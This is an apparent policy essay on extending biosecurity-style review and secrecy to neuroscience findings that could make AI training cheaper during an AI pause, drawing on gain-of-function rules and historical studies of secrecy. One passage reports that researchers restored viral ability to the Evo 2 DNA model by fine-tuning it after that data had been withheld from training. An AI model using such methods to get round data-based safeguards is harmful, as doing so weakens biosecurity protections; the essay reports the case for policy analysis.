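Under the July policy, a scientist who wants a federal grant must first decide whether the project involves a "biological agent", which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material, toxin or component of these that can cause harm. The earlier policies named particular germs, but this one covers any agent that meets the definition. If the project involves one, the scientist must ask whether the work could produce any of seven outcomes, including greater harmfulness, easier spread and resistance to treatment, and finally whether the outcome could have "significant negative societal consequences". The scientist then signs a statement with the answers.

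An official at the university certifies every application. If the scientist thinks the project might qualify, a university committee of at least five life scientists helps write an analysis of its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the university's answers and can overrule them. Any potentially dangerous project that the agency wants to fund then goes to a single national review body, which should reply within 90 days.

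The government will not fund work that meets the full definition. A project that might produce a dangerous result, but does not meet the full definition, can go ahead once the national body is satisfied that changes to the experiment will prevent that result. The university committee then checks the project at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly begins to meet the full definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

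The policy gives much less attention to publication, suggesting but not requiring that journals consider extra review for such papers. The government enforces the policy mainly through funding. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A university that takes any federal life-science funding must also watch for dangerous work that other funders pay for. Companies and institutes without such funding are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy. The policy acknowledges that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research.

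### What auditors and critics found

The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that, under the old system, the national panel reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and January 2023, all referred by NIH. This may be because few scientists proposed such work or because agencies failed to refer it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not rule out the second explanation. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that officials had never defined "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework. The wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*), so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO asked for a clear standard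 and more public information about the reviews. The department was still working on the second request in March 2025, according to GAO. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) again criticized the secrecy of the reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

Both the old and new systems depend on scientists identifying their own risky work. In 2022 a Boston University group altered the Covid virus, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city had approved the work. Headlines about a deadly new strain were misleading, because the altered strain was less lethal in mice than the original (Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022). But the university and its main funder had read the same rules and disagreed about whether the experiment needed review.

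The July policy tries to fix this by penalizing false statements and letting the national body audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe. It also defines "potential" to mean that experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is better than leaving the word undefined, though experts could still disagree about what is trivial.

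Many microbiologists fear that such rules will stop useful work. When the 2025 order appeared, experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health said it was vague enough to cover low-risk studies with high potential benefit. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the July policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats" if officials shut down everything it covers (ASM, 2026). An official of the society told CIDRAP that the country should spend more on safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

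Supporters of the policy reply that it is partly vague on purpose, because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for tighter control, welcomes its case-by-case treatment of the grey areas and thinks scientists should carry the responsibility because they know the work. The policy also allows faster review in emergencies and exempts the development of essential medical products. Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, told *Science* that the rules could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). That seems the fairest judgement while the guidance is missing. GAO also found no broad agreement about what gain-of-function research has directly led to, so reviewers have to weigh a disputed benefit against a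 risk that nobody can measure well.

### Tiered access to biological data

Some biosecurity researchers now want to control data as well as experiments, because an AI model trained on data about pathogens might help someone design one. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a large model of DNA, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The model handled those viruses badly, as they intended. But later that year other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further on virus sequences, which are freely available.

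In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort new biological data into levels, similar to laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, but a small share, chiefly measurements linking a pathogen's genes to its dangerous properties, would be available only to vetted users on secure computers. No government has adopted the scheme, and it would not withdraw data that is already public.

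Governments already restrict some biological data for other reasons. NIH lets only approved users see much of its human genetic data, and proposed stricter rules in December 2025, mainly to protect privacy. A bill introduced in September 2026 would direct a federal agency to protect genetic data systems, according to The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These measures are meant to prevent theft or misuse of personal data, and do not require anyone to judge whether the data would teach an outsider to do something dangerous.

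The same system could hold recordings from a mouse's cortex. A neuroscientist abroad would apply, name a project, and analyse the data on a monitored computer without downloading it. This would make most sense for new recordings that follow the same synapses while an animal learns. But an archive manager would have to predict which recordings contain evidence of an undiscovered algorithm, whereas a virologist can at least recognise a measurement of how well a virus spreads.

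Such a scheme would also reverse current policy. NIH expects the scientists it funds to share their data, and since October 2026 it has required them to report their progress in doing so. Mouse recordings raise no privacy problem, so the agency has had no reason to restrict them.

### What neuroscience has and lacks

| What review in biology uses | Counterpart in neuroscience |
| --- | --- |
| A defined class of dangerous agents | None. Cortical tissue is harmless, and a learning rule is information |
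| Seven dangerous outcomes | Partial. Officials could list effects on AI training, but only a test in artificial networks would reveal them |
| University committees | Yes, but they look for cruelty to animals, harm to volunteers and unsafe genetic work |
| Federal grants | Yes for most university laboratories, no for Flourish or Astera |
| Controls on physical samples | None that would matter, since a reader can use a rule without the mouse |

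The committees are the most promising part of biology's review system for neuroscience. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls biosafety committees, human-research boards and animal-research committees the three foundational pillars of oversight. A university laboratory normally cannot record from a mouse's brain until the animal committee approves the procedures, so somebody outside the laboratory knows about the project before it starts.

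These committees would need a new job, however. The animal committee considers pain and anaesthesia. Under the federal rules for research on people, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks they consider, yet a pause would raise almost exactly that question. The biosafety committee reviews research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made). A draft policy would add natural germs and toxins that could harm people, according to a table of proposed changes from NIH (2026). The committee might review the modified virus that a laboratory uses to make neurons glow, but have no reason to discuss what the glowing neurons reveal.

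Officials can list a neurotechnology for restriction when it is a device. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) describes an October 2026 Treasury proposal to bar Americans from certain investments in foreign companies that develop or produce brain-computer interfaces. A company knows whether it makes these interfaces, but a plasticity laboratory doesn't know whether it is about to find a better way to train AI.

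### A learning rule under review

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant works out how synapses in mouse cortex correct errors. The scientists program this learning rule into small artificial networks, find that it needs less computation than backpropagation, and write a paper.

Under the current policy, nothing would happen. The scientists would have truthfully stated in their grant application that they were not working with a dangerous biological agent, and an auditor who checked it would have agreed. The tests in artificial networks would also fall outside the ban, because the policy permits purely computational research unless it involves an institution, person or country of concern. The government will not fund life-science research on any subject in a country of concern, so a joint mouse project there would lose its funding whatever it found. The policy's definition of serious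 harm includes harm from information and to national security, so a powerful learning rule might well meet it. But reviewers would never reach that question, because the one about biological agents comes first.

A government that had imposed a pause could add an eighth outcome to the list, such as "substantially reducing the computation needed to train general-purpose AI", and drop the requirement for a biological agent. Reviewing proposals against it would still fail, because nobody can tell in advance which project will produce that outcome. If one of 1,000 plasticity projects were going to find a rule that cuts computation tenfold, experts would rightly rate the outcome as highly unlikely for each project, and all 1,000 would pass. If reviewers instead treated a one-in-a-thousand chance as enough to require closer review, they would have to examine every project.

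Like a narrowly drawn secrecy law, review would have to begin later, when a laboratory first compares a brain-derived learning rule with backpropagation. The 24-hour rule would fit this stage. A laboratory that saw a clear advantage over backpropagation would stop work, tell the university and the agency, and keep the result off preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review.

The reviewers would then have to judge how good the learning rule is. Suppose it needs half as much computation as backpropagation on a task that takes backpropagation 10¹⁸ operations, and a third as much on one that takes 10²⁰. Its advantage has grown 1.5-fold for a hundredfold increase in scale. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, it would be almost sevenfold at 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's cap. But it might stay at threefold, or vanish, as the advantages of new methods often do on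 larger problems. A policy of restricting fivefold gains would apply to the paper in the first case but not in the other two.

Reviewers could narrow the range with a larger test. Sixteen H100 chips could run one comparison at 10²² operations in about nine days, though a fair test would need several runs to tune each method. This is cheap for a government, and it would give the reviewers better evidence than virologists usually have about whether a pathogen would spread among people. But it would also produce a tested and tuned version of the rule they want to keep secret, so they would need a secure laboratory and few staff. The review bodies in the July policy could not run such a test. University committees need no members other than life scientists, and the fields specified for the national body include microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement, but not neuroscience or machine learning.

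Reviewers would also have to weigh the benefits of publication. A virologist can argue that an experiment will help to make a vaccine, and biology panels have some experience with such claims. With the learning rule, one reviewer might value a faster route to emulation, another might value new treatments for memory loss, and a third might think emulation should wait. They would have no past decisions to guide them, and unless the statute specified how much the emulation project was worth, they would set national policy through decisions on individual manuscripts.

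If the panel decided that the learning rule was dangerous, it would have fewer options than reviewers have in biology. The July policy relies on changes to experiments, such as replacing a dangerous strain with a weakened one, which often lets virologists answer much the same question, but a weakened learning rule would describe the cortex incorrectly. The panel could ask the authors to leave out the equation and publish the recordings that support it, but then other neuroscientists could not check the claim, and AI developers would still learn which recordings to analyse. It could also ask the authors to wait, which is the request that flu researchers accepted.

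The panel's public reports could also undo the secrecy. GAO wants more openness about how officials review pathogens, and the national body must publish its recommendations every year without sensitive details. A terrorist would learn little from an announcement that officials had stopped a virus experiment, since everyone knows that viruses can become more dangerous. But announcing that they had held back a paper on cortical learning would reveal as much as a lawsuit would. The panel could report its decisions years late or mix them with decisions on other subjects, but then outsiders could not easily tell whether it was suppressing harmless science.

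These rules would apply to a university group funded by Astera if the university also took federal life-science money, but they would not apply to Flourish's own scientists. Those scientists could agree to a voluntary halt, as the flu researchers did, though Flourish raised its money to find and use the brain's algorithm.

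## Would secrecy cripple emulation research?

The effect would depend on how much became secret. If a government withheld only a tested learning rule, emulation would probably slow at a late stage, when researchers wanted their models to learn. Also restricting wiring maps, recordings and software would do much more damage, because the field is small and researchers rely on each other's materials. Studies of earlier barriers to scientific exchange suggest how large the damage might be, although none concerns emulation.

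### What emulation laboratories take from one another

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting those in neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. The work requires recording from living brains, mapping dead ones and building simulations, and few laboratories can do all three.

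The fruit fly brain map relied heavily on work by other groups. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in a single female fly. The project used electron microscope images that another team had already made public, and outside groups supplied the predictions of where the synapses were and which chemical each neuron releases. A program traced the neurons through the images, but people had to correct mistakes such as cutting one neuron in two or fusing two into one. This proofreading took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

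Many laboratories shared the proofreading. At first, fly researchers corrected the neurons that interested them. Later, teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. Dorkenwald and colleagues name nearly 300 contributors at more than 40 organisations, including a company in the Philippines and a high school in Taiwan. Most of the laboratories study how flies see, smell or walk and were not attempting emulation, but they had a reason to help because they could use the finished map.

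Collaborators of Dorkenwald and colleagues used the list of cell types from an earlier map of part of another fly's brain as a starting point. When they compared the two maps, the cell counts and the strong connections largely agreed. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells, vary a lot from fly to fly. This matters for emulation because researchers who want to know how learning changes a brain will need maps of many brains, and probably more than one laboratory to make them.

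A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. At the fly project's pace, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 16,600 person-years, and probably longer, because mouse neurons are larger. Asimov Press reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, though its own figures give a share between 86% and 95%. A government could afford to do this in secret, but finishing in ten years would take about 1,700 proofreaders with security clearances, more than three times the number of people now working directly on emulation.

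Better tools have made a closed project much easier. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. He credits three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which makes its connections visible under light microscopes, E11 Bio can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and Google's PATHFINDER does much of the proofreading. A university laboratory, a nonprofit and a company developed these methods separately and published them, so each could build on the others' work.

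The proofreading programs also learned from shared data. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,000 expert corrections from open maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained one program on all four. A secret project could download such a program and do with a small staff what once took a worldwide community. It could rely on earlier open work for some years, but it would fall behind once it needed something new, such as corrections for a brain region that no open project had mapped.

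Recordings of neural activity are scarcer than wiring maps. The State of Brain Emulation Report's short summary says the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers almost never have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Choosing between models that fit the same recordings takes further experiments, such as switching particular neurons on or off and watching how the others respond. Different laboratories have the equipment for different experiments, so a rule that stopped them from pooling results would restrict access to the data the field most needs.

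### Where the learning rule becomes necessary

Most of this work does not require anyone to know how the cortex learns.

| Step | What a laboratory needs from others | Does it need the learning rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging tissue and tracing neurons | Chemical methods, software, corrected examples | No |
| Identifying cell types and molecules | Earlier maps, agreed names | No |
| Recording activity | Data from equipment it does not own | No |
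| Building a model that runs for seconds or minutes | Wiring maps, recordings, simulation software | No |
| Finding out how connections change | Recordings of the same synapses during learning, other people's candidate rules | This step looks for it |
| Running a model that learns | The rule, or a fitted model that contains it | Yes |
| Checking that the model learns as the animal does | Experiments on learning in other laboratories | Yes, for the people running the model |

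The first four steps account for all the costs quoted above. The field could spend years on them, and researchers plan to start with models that cannot learn. So if a government classified a cortical learning rule, nearly everyone in the field could continue their current work.

Secrecy would do more harm to the search for the learning rule. A laboratory that thinks it has found one needs others to test it in different animals and brain areas, because the signals recorded so far, such as those in Harnett's mice, are faint. If officials classified the result then and it was wrong, few people could correct it. The emulation team might build the mistake into its model and spend years trying to find out why the model learned badly.

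The last step in the table is easier to protect. Outside laboratories could publish how mice learn a task, and a cleared team could check whether its model learned the task the same way without revealing the learning rule to them. But the team would sometimes need an experiment that nobody had done, and requesting it might show a neuroscientist which idea the team was testing.

Requiring security clearances would also make it harder to recruit foreign scientists. The contributors to the fly map worked in about a dozen countries, and a government can't easily clear foreign citizens. American officials could admit allied scientists to a joint programme, as they did with British physicists during the Second World War, but every country they left out would be denied the learning rule and have a reason to look for it.

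### Would openness make emulation safer?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software for emulation research, but their conclusion depends on computer security. An emulation is a file, so a thief could copy it and run as many copies as his computers allowed, and a great many if he could also take over other people's computers. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open methods would make emulation safer if its owners can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They recommend openness because they think some arguments point towards the first case.

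The effects of openness depend heavily on computer security. When computers are secure, openness lets many groups reach emulation at about the same time and look for faults in each other's work, so no single group gets a long lead. But when they are insecure, anyone who can steal computing power also has published instructions for using it.

Their conclusion does not settle what to do during a pause, because they were weighing the dangers of emulations themselves. The danger from a published learning rule is that somebody will train AI with it, which requires no break-in, so good security does not make the rule safe to publish.

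However, the learning rule would be hard to keep secret if computer security were bad. A description of it might fill a few pages, which a thief could copy in a second. The images of a mouse brain would fill about 500 petabytes, which would take nearly 13 years to copy at ten gigabits a second. So if computers are as insecure as in Eckersley and Sandberg's worse case, secrecy would protect the large datasets, which are of little use to an AI developer, much better than the rule, which is of most use. A government could keep the rule on machines with no outside connection, but the emulation team would then have to work on those machines too.

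Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower, because its effects would be more gradual. On this view, secrecy that delayed emulation by a decade would make it more dangerous, although less so under the MIRI draft, which would also restrict research into better AI chips. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. A government that allowed brain maps to be published but kept learning rules secret would push the field in that direction.

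### Measuring what secrecy does to science

The First World War broke off scientific exchange more completely than a secrecy law would. Journals arrived late or not at all, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effect using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably had not seen the new work, rather than refusing to cite enemies.

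Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the war, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and coined fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

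The war could have caused such a decline in other ways, for instance by taking chemists away to develop poison gas. But the result held when Iaria and colleagues left chemists out, and when they allowed for the war's different effects on each country and field. They also collected 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate.

Classifying a learning rule would withhold only one result, so forecasting a 30% fall in neuroscientists' output would be very pessimistic. But two of the study's findings suggest that the number of withheld papers would understate the loss. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most. An explanation of how the cortex learns would surely be in the top 1%, and the people it would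 help most are probably the ones a government would want working on emulation.

The United States imposed secrecy on inventions on a large scale during the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could issue secrecy orders like the one Davida received in 1978, but inventors could not appeal them. It issued about 11,200, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, and cancelled nearly all of them on the same day in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affected the inventors and everyone else. It leaves out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

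Gross first compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that had been made secret. Firms with high shares were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and firms without a research contract from the main wartime science agency. Gross cannot be sure that these firms invented less, because some may have kept their inventions as trade secrets instead. But large firms should have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, and they reacted less.

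Gross measured the effect on other inventors by comparing inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time. The orders all ended together, so an invention that became secret in 1940 stayed hidden for up to five years, while one from 1945 might stay hidden for a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite the secret inventions of 1945 than those of 1940, after allowing for differences between fields and years. The gap appeared mostly in patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work before the ideas began to circulate again.

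Gross found no such loss for inventions by government research contractors. These contractors had a customer and could ask permission to share secret work with other trusted firms, particularly military suppliers. They are the closest parallel to an emulation programme with cleared staff, so the result is encouraging, although the study could have missed a real effect. The firms that suffered are more like a small university laboratory that makes a discovery, has to stop talking about it, and gets no part in the secret programme.

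The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that other patents and books began to use them much more in 1945. This is somewhat encouraging for a government considering a pause, but it would have less help from scientists. The wartime inventors were at war with the countries they were hiding their inventions from, and they had brought those inventions to a government office themselves.

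A milder barrier can also change what scientists study. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice. One of them, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen cells, and neuroscientists now use it routinely. Universities needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) describes how agreements between the NIH and DuPont in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

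Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared these mice with others the agreements did not cover, using citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new kind of engineered mouse. After the agreements, citations to the newly accessible mice rose relative to the others. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not used the mouse before, and more of them concerned subjects that nobody had studied with it. Scientists also kept creating new mice of these types at the same rate or faster. In an earlier draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) found that the extra work on Cre-lox mice, which had been especially hard to get, appeared mainly in basic research journals.

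The papers about these mice were public throughout, so the study measures only the effect of licences and paperwork. An archive that gave brain recordings only to approved users would impose a similar burden. Established laboratories would fill in the forms, but newcomers who wanted to try an odd idea would be the most likely to stay away, and the field would not know what research it had lost.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories that held certain dangerous germs to register and their staff to pass background checks. In 2010, Dias and colleagues compared papers on two of these germs, anthrax and Ebola, with papers on a common bacterium outside the rules. Research on the controlled germs grew, but the number of papers per dollar of funding fell sharply, and scientists came and went faster than in the comparison field. The rules may not explain all of the higher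 cost, because the government was also spending heavily on biodefence, and a field that grows so quickly usually spends some of the money on new buildings and training. Still, the study suggests that security rules can make a field less efficient even while it grows.

### Secret projects that succeeded

The obvious objection is that the wartime bomb project solved very hard problems in secret in a few years. But its physicists had a known goal and could tell whether they had reached it. The government could also afford to try several ways of producing bomb material at once, which no university could have done, and it effectively became the only employer of many of the best physicists in the Allied countries.

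Scientists inside the project were also fairly open with one another. General Groves wanted each group to know only what its own task required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where cleared scientists could discuss the whole problem. A secret emulation project could hold similar meetings, but more people would then know the learning rule and could leak it, as Fuchs and Hall leaked the bomb design.

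Secret cryptology succeeded with less money. Mathematicians at GCHQ found public-key cryptography years before anyone published it, and they needed little more than paper and a few capable colleagues. But GCHQ made little use of the idea. After Diffie and Hellman published it in 1976, academics and companies used it to build the systems that protect bank transfers and websites. Secrecy did not prevent the discovery, but it kept the idea from people who would have found uses for it. Emulation researchers face a further problem, because they can't check a theory of the cortex on paper alone.

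AI companies are the most recent example. The leading ones now publish little about how they train their models, and the models keep improving. But they started from open research, including Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, and they still use a great deal of open software. Their engineers take what they know with them when they change employers. The companies can also test a new method within days by training a small model, whereas a neuroscientist may have to train animals for weeks. Even with these advantages, secrecy seems to hinder them. They differ widely in how much computation they need for the same capability, which suggests that some are struggling with problems that others have already solved.

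Emulation research could gain some of these advantages. Flourish already has one employer and $500 million, and Zanichelli and colleagues think nonprofits with a single engineering goal, or specialised companies, may suit the large mapping projects better than university laboratories. A government could fund a similar organisation and require everyone in it to hold a security clearance.

Money could not so easily give a secret emulation program a clear goal. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard test of whether an emulation is good. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, had roughly €1 billion over a decade and absorbed goals from the earlier Blue Brain simulation project. According to State of Brain Emulation 2025, an online guide to the report, Blue Brain advanced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to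 reach than expected.

Mapping a mouse brain has a clear goal, and a well-funded closed project could probably achieve it. But a government has less reason to hide a single wiring map than any other part of the work. Finding the learning rule is closer to the open-ended research where the studies of secrecy found the greatest losses, because nobody knows which experiment or which outsider will supply the missing idea.

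### What medicine would lose

Many scientists study how connections between neurons change because they want to treat disease. After a stroke, practice can help the surviving parts of the brain take over some lost functions. US regulators have approved a device that stimulates a nerve in the neck while a patient practises arm movements. The stimulation makes the brain release chemicals that help strengthen recently active connections. Harnett calls this kind of broadcast signal inefficient. If the cortex sends individual neurons their own teaching signals, engineers might eventually design a device that imitates them.

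In Alzheimer's disease, synapses weaken and disappear. Researchers can more easily judge a drug meant to restore learning if they know what normal learning looks like. Epilepsy may involve unwanted learning. In animals, repeated mild stimulation of some brain areas can gradually produce seizures, apparently because it strengthens the pathways that carry them. Knowing when connections strengthen might help doctors interrupt the process.

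Emulation also has medical uses. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who hope to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness on a model before trying them in living subjects, which would save time and money. A model without a learning rule could simulate the first minutes of a drug's effect, but would be much less useful for simulating recovery from a stroke, which takes months and consists largely of learning.

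Doctors would not always need the findings that worry the designers of a compute cap. A drug company mostly wants to know which molecules strengthen a synapse, which neuroscientists have published for decades, while an AI developer wants to know how the brain selects which synapses to strengthen. Makers of stimulation devices want to know both, so secrecy would harm them more than it would harm drug companies.

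A government could reduce the harm by giving security clearance to some medical researchers. Regulators already examine companies' confidential data before approving a drug, so they could in principle approve a device whose makers kept the underlying learning rule secret. But doctors would have to prescribe it without access to the reasoning behind it, and academic groups without clearance could not improve it. Fewer companies would probably try to develop such devices as a result.

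Secrecy would delay treatments that depend on uncleared researchers for about as long as it protected the cap. If it kept a learning rule from outsiders for eight years, AI developers and uncleared medical researchers would both get the rule eight years later. Patients might not notice at first, because a new treatment often takes more than a decade to reach them, but it would eventually arrive up to eight years later than it otherwise would have.

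## Which findings would be worth withholding, and how?

A government should withhold a finding only if outsiders would need years to reach it, it would make AI training much cheaper, and emulation researchers and doctors could manage without it in the meantime. Most findings in neuroscience don't meet all three conditions. When several groups are close to the same result, a delay of a few months would probably do more good than classification. Classification makes more sense for a powerful learning rule that only a large emulation project could have found, but good controls on AI developers might make classification unnecessary even then.

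### A test for withholding

Suppose a laboratory has found a learning rule and officials must decide whether to keep it secret. Let T be the average number of years before AI developers would have the rule anyway, because someone else found it or because it leaked. Let g be the damage the rule would do to the pause in each year that developers had it, and c the damage that secrecy does each year to emulation and medicine. Secrecy also has a one-off cost, F, which includes court cases, security clearances and the hint that rivals get when a laboratory falls silent. The net benefit of withholding is

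N = T × (g − c) − F.

The common unit for these quantities is the damage that a tenfold gain in training efficiency would do in a year. A gain of G scores g = log₁₀ G, so a threefold gain scores 0.48 and a hundredfold gain scores 2. This scale is rough, since a second tenfold gain would probably weaken a compute cap more than the first.

T multiplies both g and c because uncleared doctors would wait about as long for the rule as AI developers would. If c is larger than g, keeping the secret longer makes things worse. If g is larger, the secret has to last F / (g − c) years to make up for the one-off loss F.

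If each of n outside groups finds the rule at a constant rate of r a year, and it leaks at a constant rate of q a year, then T = 1 / (nr + q). The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Several groups are close | Only a large emulation project could reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of rediscovery | Five groups at 0.2 a year each | One rival project at 0.05 a year |
| Rate of leaks | 0.05 a year | 0.05 a year |
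| T | 0.95 years | 10 years |
| g, for a tenfold gain | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit, N | −0.2 | +7 |

When several groups are close, whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on the number of rivals. With two rivals instead of five, T rises to 2.2 years and N to about +0.8. With five, the learning rule would have to make training about eighteen times more efficient before secrecy was worthwhile. Officials would have to guess the number of rivals, because companies do not announce how close they are to a result.

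When only a large project could reach the result, the result's usefulness to AI matters most. N would still be above 4 if the number of rivals doubled, but it would fall to zero if the rule gave only a twofold gain. The gain could be that small, because a finding that takes a whole-brain project to reach may depend on biological detail that an engineer cannot use. This is also the only case where spending on security is worthwhile. Stopping every leak would double T to 20 years, whereas with five rivals it would add about two and a half weeks.

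Ten years is within the range of the few known cases. GCHQ's discoveries in cryptography came four and six years before the public ones, and IBM's came about sixteen years before. But the people who kept those secrets had agreed to do so when they took the job.

The size of c depends on how much emulation is worth. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce existential risk by only 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars. The figure is low partly because the memo treats a global moratorium on AI as unlikely. Once governments had imposed one, emulation would be worth considerably more by the same reasoning, and c would rise. In the large-project case, secrecy would become a mistake only if c reached 0.9, and c would probably stay well below that if the project's own cleared scientists could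 use the rule.

### What shortens the time to rediscovery

Open data lets people look for a learning rule without paying for the experiment. Anyone can download the MICrONS map, and biologists have published atlases of the genes that each type of cell in the mouse cortex uses. If Byrnes is right that small grants have already paid for most of what a whole-brain project would measure in the cortex, few findings about cortical learning belong in the right-hand column of the table. The most likely exception is a rule that researchers could find only with both a wiring map and weeks of recordings from the same animal, which they almost never have.

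Well-funded commercial groups are looking for the same thing. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October to train AI with less data and computation. One of its two lead investors, Lux Capital, also backed Flourish. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* ("ChatGPT may become obsolete"), relaying *Wired*'s reporting, says Flourish has hired more than 20 specialists and is negotiating with a large chipmaker to put its algorithms into phone processors. Rivals could buy such a phone and take the chip apart, so a commercial secret might not last long after the first sale. The same article mentions research in which a fruit fly's neural network proved ten times as efficient as the transformer, but it does not explain how this was measured, so the figure is little evidence about training costs.

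A company that finds the rule has no reason to publish it, but the company is itself an AI developer, so its discovery would end the protection just as publication would. A research ban like the one in the MIRI draft would make secrecy in neuroscience more useful, because companies would have to stop looking for ways to cut training costs, and n would fall. If the ban were weak, officials could stop every university laboratory from publishing and still gain only a year or two.

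AI systems that do research could speed up all of these groups. The pause that Scher and colleagues propose would not remove these systems, because it is meant to preserve access to existing AI while halting the development of more capable systems. An existing model could read the published work on plasticity, turn each candidate rule into a program and test it on small networks. Nobody knows how well today's systems would do this. They could not show which rule the cortex uses, since that takes animal experiments, but an AI developer only wants to know which rule trains a network best, and a computer can check that.

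If AI doubled the rate at which every group made discoveries, N in the large-project case would fall from 7 to about 4, so withholding would still be worthwhile. Secrecy would become even less effective than in that case if AI let small groups make discoveries that now require a large project.

### Why a hint can be enough

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard needs only a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many published facts is the important one.

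A cortical learning rule could pose data, idea and attention hazards. The equation is the data, and the news that the cortex uses something much better than backpropagation is the idea. But theorists have already published many candidate rules, so the most serious hazard may be drawing attention to the right one. If there were 32 candidates, an AI developer could identify it from the answers to only five yes-or-no questions. Officials would have to guard a very small amount of information, which a conference speaker could give away by visibly reacting to a slide.

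Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Legal fees are therefore not the main part of the one-off cost F in the test, since a famous laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing could bring new rivals into the search and shorten T.

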